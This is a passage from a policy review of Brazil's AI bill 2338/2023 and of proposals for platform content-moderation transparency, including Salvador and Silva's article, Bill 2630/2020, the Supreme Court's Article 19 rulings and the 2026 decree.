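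Another of the senator's amendments would have taken court software off the high-risk list if a human supervised it. Gomes replied that people may trust a computer's answer too much to question it. This good objection also applies to Lelis's proposal that an official sign each AI-assisted decision, because a signature makes somebody answerable without showing that the official checked anything.

Gomes's November version would have banned any system that made it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the developer's intention. Read literally, this could have outlawed ordinary image generators, since people can misuse almost any of them. On 3 December he moved the clause under the words "with the purpose of", which limits the ban to systems meant to produce such material. The new wording is more workable, but a careless developer could escape the ban if its system was meant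 for something else.

The third dispute was over who should decide what counts as high-risk. Mecias de Jesus proposed leaving the classification to sector regulators, each of which would analyse the effects of regulation in its own field. Gomes rejected the amendment, arguing that his text already gave them a larger role. His text did include most of what the amendment sought, since sector regulators draw up the detailed lists of high-risk systems in their markets, while the coordinating authority issues general guidance and publishes the combined list.

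There is a reasonable case for this, since a health regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a data protection authority does. But two regulators may classify similar systems differently, and a regulator close to its industry may be slow to list any systems. Gomes insisted on keeping the list open to new uses, partly because companies in unlisted sectors would otherwise have an unfair advantage over those with duties to meet.

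He made further concessions on internet platforms. The November version counted large-scale automated recommendation of content as high-risk when it aimed to keep people online and could endanger fundamental rights. On 3 December he deleted this item as too vague and a possible threat to free expression. He kept risks to the integrity of information among the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, so regulators could still have added recommendation systems later. But two days later the committee accepted an amendment he had just rejected, under which only a separate law could regulate AI that moderates or recommends content, and this probably removed that option.

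### Too weak or too burdensome

Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, told Brasil de Fato that passing the bill was urgent because Brazilians were already using AI and many digital artists were losing their jobs to it.

Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho wanted stronger protection for workers and proposed guaranteeing human review when an automated decision punishes or dismisses a worker. Gomes answered that the text already contained minimum guarantees and that the executive branch should develop the policy further. The bill gives his reply some support, because it lists software used to end employment contracts as high-risk, which allows affected workers to request a human review.

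Pacheco's list of high-risk uses covered software that distributes tasks among workers, but Gomes's does not mention it. The omission could matter a great deal to a courier whose app decides which deliveries she gets. She might still argue that the app also evaluates her performance, which is on Gomes's list, but she would have to prove it.

The federal audit court (TCU) made the opposite criticism. After reviewing the AI bills before Congress, it warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. It preferred flexible rules that could change with the technology. Gomes's June 2024 report, reproduced in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024), records the warning.

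Businesses had plenty of opportunity to make the same case. That agenda is for a hearing on risk categories on 1 July 2024, and six of the eight listed speakers came from or worked for companies or business organisations. The others were a professor and a member of the national cybersecurity committee. No union or consumer group was listed, although this was one of many hearings.

Gomes responded to such criticism by exempting research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions, and by adding simpler rules for open standards and projects in the public interest. In his November vote he described the new approach as relying less on checks in advance and more on action afterwards. He contrasted it with the European Union's precautionary rules, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economy. A clause added in December requires the SIA to study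 periodically whether the law needs updating.

These changes meet much of the TCU's concern, but the flexibility may also leave developers unsure of their duties until the regulators publish their lists. Writing in RIL, Melo Júnior and Oliveira wanted an AI law largely so that developers and investors would know the rules, and the Senate's text delays much of that certainty.

Dalmoro, also writing outside RIL, makes a different criticism. He concludes that senators moved the bill away from responsive regulation, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and turns to penalties when a company does not cooperate. He compared four versions of the bill using software that counts terms and maps which ones occur together, a method poorly suited to detecting a change from "must" to "may". The voluntary assessment looks quite close to what the theory recommends, since a company benefits if it cooperates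 and a regulator can demand the assessment if it does not.

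## Why platforms should disclose how they moderate content

The Senate's version of Bill 2338/2023 leaves AI that moderates or recommends online content to a separate law, and Brazil still has no general law of that kind. In *Por que exigir das plataformas digitais transparência na moderação de conteúdo?*, Salvador and Silva (2025) ask what such a law should achieve by requiring platforms to disclose how they moderate. Both work at the Fundação Getulio Vargas law school in São Paulo, and their article appeared in RIL's April–June 2025 issue. They define moderation broadly, to include promoting a post or limiting its reach as well as removing it.

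They argue that legislators should decide what disclosure is for before deciding what platforms must publish. They propose four objectives: improving moderation, letting users protect their rights, exposing governments that use platforms to control speech, and building public trust in moderation.

### How they arrived at four objectives

The authors searched Sigalei, a service that tracks legislation, for bills containing the Portuguese for "social network" or "social networks". They found 337, introduced between 1 January 2020 and 6 April 2022, and picked out by hand the 20 that would require platforms to disclose how they detect, analyse and punish content. Congress had passed none of the 20 when they finished writing. They also studied 53 articles, reports and books on transparency, including some that are not about moderation. A separate publication explains how they chose these works.

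The search would have missed a bill that used only the word "platforms" or "application providers", the term in Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. A bigger limitation is that the authors do not say how many of the 20 bills pursue each objective. The four objectives are a theory that the bills illustrate, so they cannot show what most legislators wanted.

### Why disclosure often changes nothing

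Moderation is contractual, since users accept a platform's rules when they join. Private companies may normally keep their internal affairs to themselves, so the state needs a reason to interfere. Salvador and Silva give two reasons: platforms' decisions affect public debate, including elections, and users can lose family photos, contacts or income through a mistaken ban. Even then, a regulator should demand only the information needed to reduce the harm.

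Disclosure rules cost less than most other regulation, but they work only under certain conditions, which the paper takes from the "action cycle" of Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. Dissatisfied people must receive information they can use, and it must change what they do. Their response must matter to the organisation, which must then fix the problem. For example, patients can put pressure on a bad hospital if every hospital publishes its waiting times in a comparable form.

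The cycle is harder for social networks than the hospital example suggests. Users whose friends and customers are all on one platform can hardly leave it over a bad transparency report, so advertisers, journalists and regulators have to apply much of the pressure.

Public information can also be of little use. *Análise de obrigações de transparência das plataformas de rede social*, an empirical study of the main platforms' compliance with Brazilian law, found that their information lacked clarity and precision.

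Some secrecy is legitimate because disclosure can expose users' personal data, reveal a company's trade secrets to competitors or alert a suspect to a police investigation. According to the paper, Brazilian law and scholarship have hardly settled how far trade secrets extend, which gives platforms wide discretion to refuse disclosure.

### Better moderation

For Salvador and Silva, good moderation means both removing fewer permitted posts and leaving up fewer harmful ones. A platform that deletes everything suspicious would leave up few harmful posts but remove many permitted ones.

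Researchers, journalists, campaigners, advertisers and regulators need information about how platforms moderate content. The paper proposes that platforms publish the number of posts removed and accounts banned, broken down by reason, along with data on human moderators' training, languages and working conditions. It also calls for information on how the detection software works, but accepts that some of this is commercially sensitive and that certain data should perhaps be shared only with a regulator.

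Their best example is a report that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023, as European law required. X had 2,294 moderators for English, 41 for Portuguese and 20 for Spanish. Critics attacked the company, but the authors do not report that it hired anyone as a result. The case shows that compulsory disclosure can reveal a weakness, but revealing it is only the start of the action cycle.

They also describe how advertisers threatened to leave Facebook in June 2020 over hate speech, but concede that the advertisers' information may have been inaccurate. The threat put financial pressure on the company, though no disclosure law prompted it. They expect compulsory disclosure to have similar effects, which is possible, but neither example demonstrates the whole cycle.

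### Users' ability to protect their rights

Users need to know a platform's rules before they post and its reasons when it punishes them. Leaks and academic research have shown that moderators at some platforms follow internal guidelines that differ from the published rules. This weakens the legal basis of moderation, because users cannot consent to rules they have never seen.

After removing a post, a platform should identify the rule and explain how the post broke it. Human reviewers can do this, but according to the paper it is much harder for software that has learned from a large set of past decisions. The paper leaves the minimum explanation to further technical and legal debate, which is a large gap because so much moderation is automated. Automated tools detected 5.7 million (about 93%) of the 6.1 million videos that YouTube removed in the first quarter of 2020, although detecting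 a video is not always the same as deciding to remove it.

Users also need to be able to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision, because an explanation alone does not restore a post. One of the 20 bills, by Deputy Filipe Barros, would have required platforms to give users both reasons and a chance to respond.

### Government pressure

Governments sometimes use platforms as proxies to restrict speech. In the article's argument, citizens and civil society need information about how platforms moderate content so that they can monitor the authorities. The article's abstract reverses these roles and describes the authorities as doing the monitoring.

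Many platforms already publish the number of formal removal requests they receive, broken down by source. Those figures leave out informal pressure, such as an official's email asking a company to change its rules, and this is what worries Salvador and Silva most. The law professor Danielle Citron wants platforms to report these contacts as well. Salvador and Silva consider that unreasonable because it would burden companies with the consequences of officials' secrecy. They ask only that platforms keep publishing what they already publish, in a clear form.

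By the paper's own account, then, its proposal would leave the worst cases hidden. Congress could put the duty on the officials instead and make them record every request to a platform. Oddly, the paper does not pursue this idea, even though it says this objective rests on the state's duty to act in public.

### Trust

One argument in the journal for disclosure is that people who think a penalty is fair are less likely to break the rules again. Sarah Myers West found that users who did not understand a penalty often invented explanations for it, such as political persecution. Clear rules and reasons could help. Disclosure is mainly for users, but governments and advertisers also need reasons to trust platforms.

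Building trust is the weakest basis for a legal duty to disclose, since platforms profit from trust and already have an incentive to win it. Disclosure also cannot make a bad decision fair. Someone who learns why a platform removed a harmless post may reasonably trust the platform less.

### A post removed by a filter

Suppose a woman posts a racist insult that a stranger sent her, in order to condemn it. An automated filter removes her post within seconds because its words resemble earlier posts labelled as hate speech.

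She needs to know which rule the platform applied, which words triggered the filter, whether a person was involved and how to appeal. She also needs to know whether a public authority asked for the removal. Being told only that she broke the hate speech policy would not help her argue that she was criticising the insult.

Researchers don't need users' names, but they do need to know how often a hate speech filter removes posts that broke no rule, whether it does worse in Portuguese than in English, and how much hate speech it misses. Suppose the filter removes 100,000 posts in a month, of which 5,000 broke no rule. The platform could truthfully report that 95% of its removals were correct, but a user whose post was removed could not tell whether it was one of the 5,000. The figure also doesn't show how many hateful posts stayed up. To estimate that, the platform would have to check a sample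 of the posts the filter did not remove.

The regulator needs to know how the company trained and tested the filter, what it did after finding errors, and how many appeals succeeded. With that information, the regulator could order the company to fix a fault that affects thousands of people. An audit suits this purpose better than a public report, which could reveal trade secrets and help spammers evade the filter.

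A single public report would therefore fail at least two of the three. A report of averages would not explain the woman's case to her, and one detailed enough to do so would republish the insult and might identify her.

### Where the objectives conflict

Salvador and Silva weigh their objectives against legitimate secrecy, but they do not examine conflicts among the objectives themselves. For example, publishing error rates helps outsiders improve moderation but may reduce users' trust. Platforms should publish the rates even if trust falls, because users gain little from trusting a filter that is often wrong.

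Explanations can also make moderation less effective. The paper mentions that a platform may limit a spammer's reach without telling him, so that he doesn't open new accounts. An exception for spam is sensible, but if it is too broad, ordinary users will never learn that a platform has hidden their posts.

Researchers' needs can conflict with users' privacy. ITS Rio's *Proteção de Dados e Transparência em Moderação de Conteúdo* (2021) points out that platforms process a great deal of personal data, much of it sensitive, to moderate content. A researcher who received full copies of removed posts could learn things about users that those users had tried to delete.

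The hardest conflict is that a regulator able to inspect a platform's moderation is also part of the state, and could use that access to apply the informal pressure that disclosure is supposed to expose. Giving different information to different people eases the other conflicts, but this one requires limits on what the regulator may ask for.

### Bill 2630/2020

The earliest and best known of the 20 bills is Bill 2630/2020, which Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced and Brazilians call the "fake news bill". Salvador and Silva discuss the version that the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Deputy Orlando Silva, published in April 2023. Article 21 would require platforms to describe their recommendation algorithms in their terms of use, name the main factors that determine what users see, and explain how users can change them.

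The article exempts commercial and industrial secrets, which Brazilian law does not define. A platform could withhold almost everything if judges read the exemption broadly, while competitors might learn too much if they read it narrowly. The paper proposes that judges ask what the disclosure is meant to achieve and require only the detail needed for that. This is the most practical use of the paper's four objectives, though it would work better if the bill stated its purpose.

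Disclosure had supporters on the left and the right. Orlando Silva, who supported it, belongs to the Communist Party of Brazil. Eduardo Bolsonaro, a right-wing deputy, used one of the other bills to propose periodic reports on content removals. Congress passed neither bill.

### Article 19 and the Supreme Court

Article 19 of the Marco Civil made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. On 26 June 2025, in the last week of the quarter in which RIL published the article, the Supreme Court ruled eight to three that this rule was partly unconstitutional. The court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes one of the two cases. A teacher had won compensation and an order to delete an online community, and the platform argued that it owed her nothing because it had obeyed the order.

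The court also imposed duties of transparency, due process and periodic reporting, according to the law firm BMA. These were some of the obligations that Congress had failed to enact.

On 17 June 2026 the court refined the ruling. Trench Rossi's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers' liability* (2026) explains that a platform now shares liability with the author of unlawful content if it leaves the content up after receiving a notice. The platform is not liable if it assessed the post diligently and can show reasonable doubt about whether the post was unlawful. Offences against honour, such as defamation, still require a court order. For a closed list of serious offences, platforms must act without waiting for a notice.

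These rules give platforms a stronger reason to remove doubtful posts, so explanations and appeals are more important now than when the paper was written. The reasonable-doubt defence should also encourage companies to record their decisions, but they would keep those records for use in court, where few users or researchers will see them.

### The 2026 decree and Congress

The federal government had already put much of the 2025 ruling into a decree that has been in force since July 2026. *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) requires a platform that removes a post after a notice to give the user the specific reason and the means of contesting it. Platforms must also publish annual reports on notices, advertisements and paid promotion. The ANPD supervises them and can demand information about their moderation procedures.

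The woman in the example would gain less than this suggests. Nobody sent a notice about her post, so the duty to give reasons does not clearly apply, and the annual reports need not cover removals that a filter makes on its own. The decree requires platforms' terms of use to provide for due process, but largely lets the platforms decide the details. The researcher also gets very little, although the regulator gets most of what it needs.

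The *Nota Pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026) from CGI.br, the committee that sets guidelines for Brazil's internet, concludes that the decree does not threaten free expression because removals will be transparent and open to challenge. That conclusion is too confident about automated removals. However, the decree deals well with one danger by forbidding the supervising authority to send platforms notices about individual posts.

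A decree is also easier to change than a law. The Supreme Court has repeated its call for Congress to legislate. In *Qual regulação para as redes digitais?*, Maranhão and Melo (2026) argue that court decisions treat the symptom while Brazil still lacks a law requiring platforms to be transparent.

Congress passed a law protecting children online in 2025, and the digital markets bill has gone to the Senate. But specialists treat transparency and liability for content as a separate part of platform regulation, according to Diário do Nordeste's *O que está em jogo no avanço das regras para big techs* (2026). President Lula promised to advance platform regulation more broadly after his re-election in October.

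The Supreme Court may again act first. It has set 16 December as the date for four appeals on platforms' liability for users' posts, with Google and Facebook among the appellants (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court Sets Dec 16 Tech Case*).
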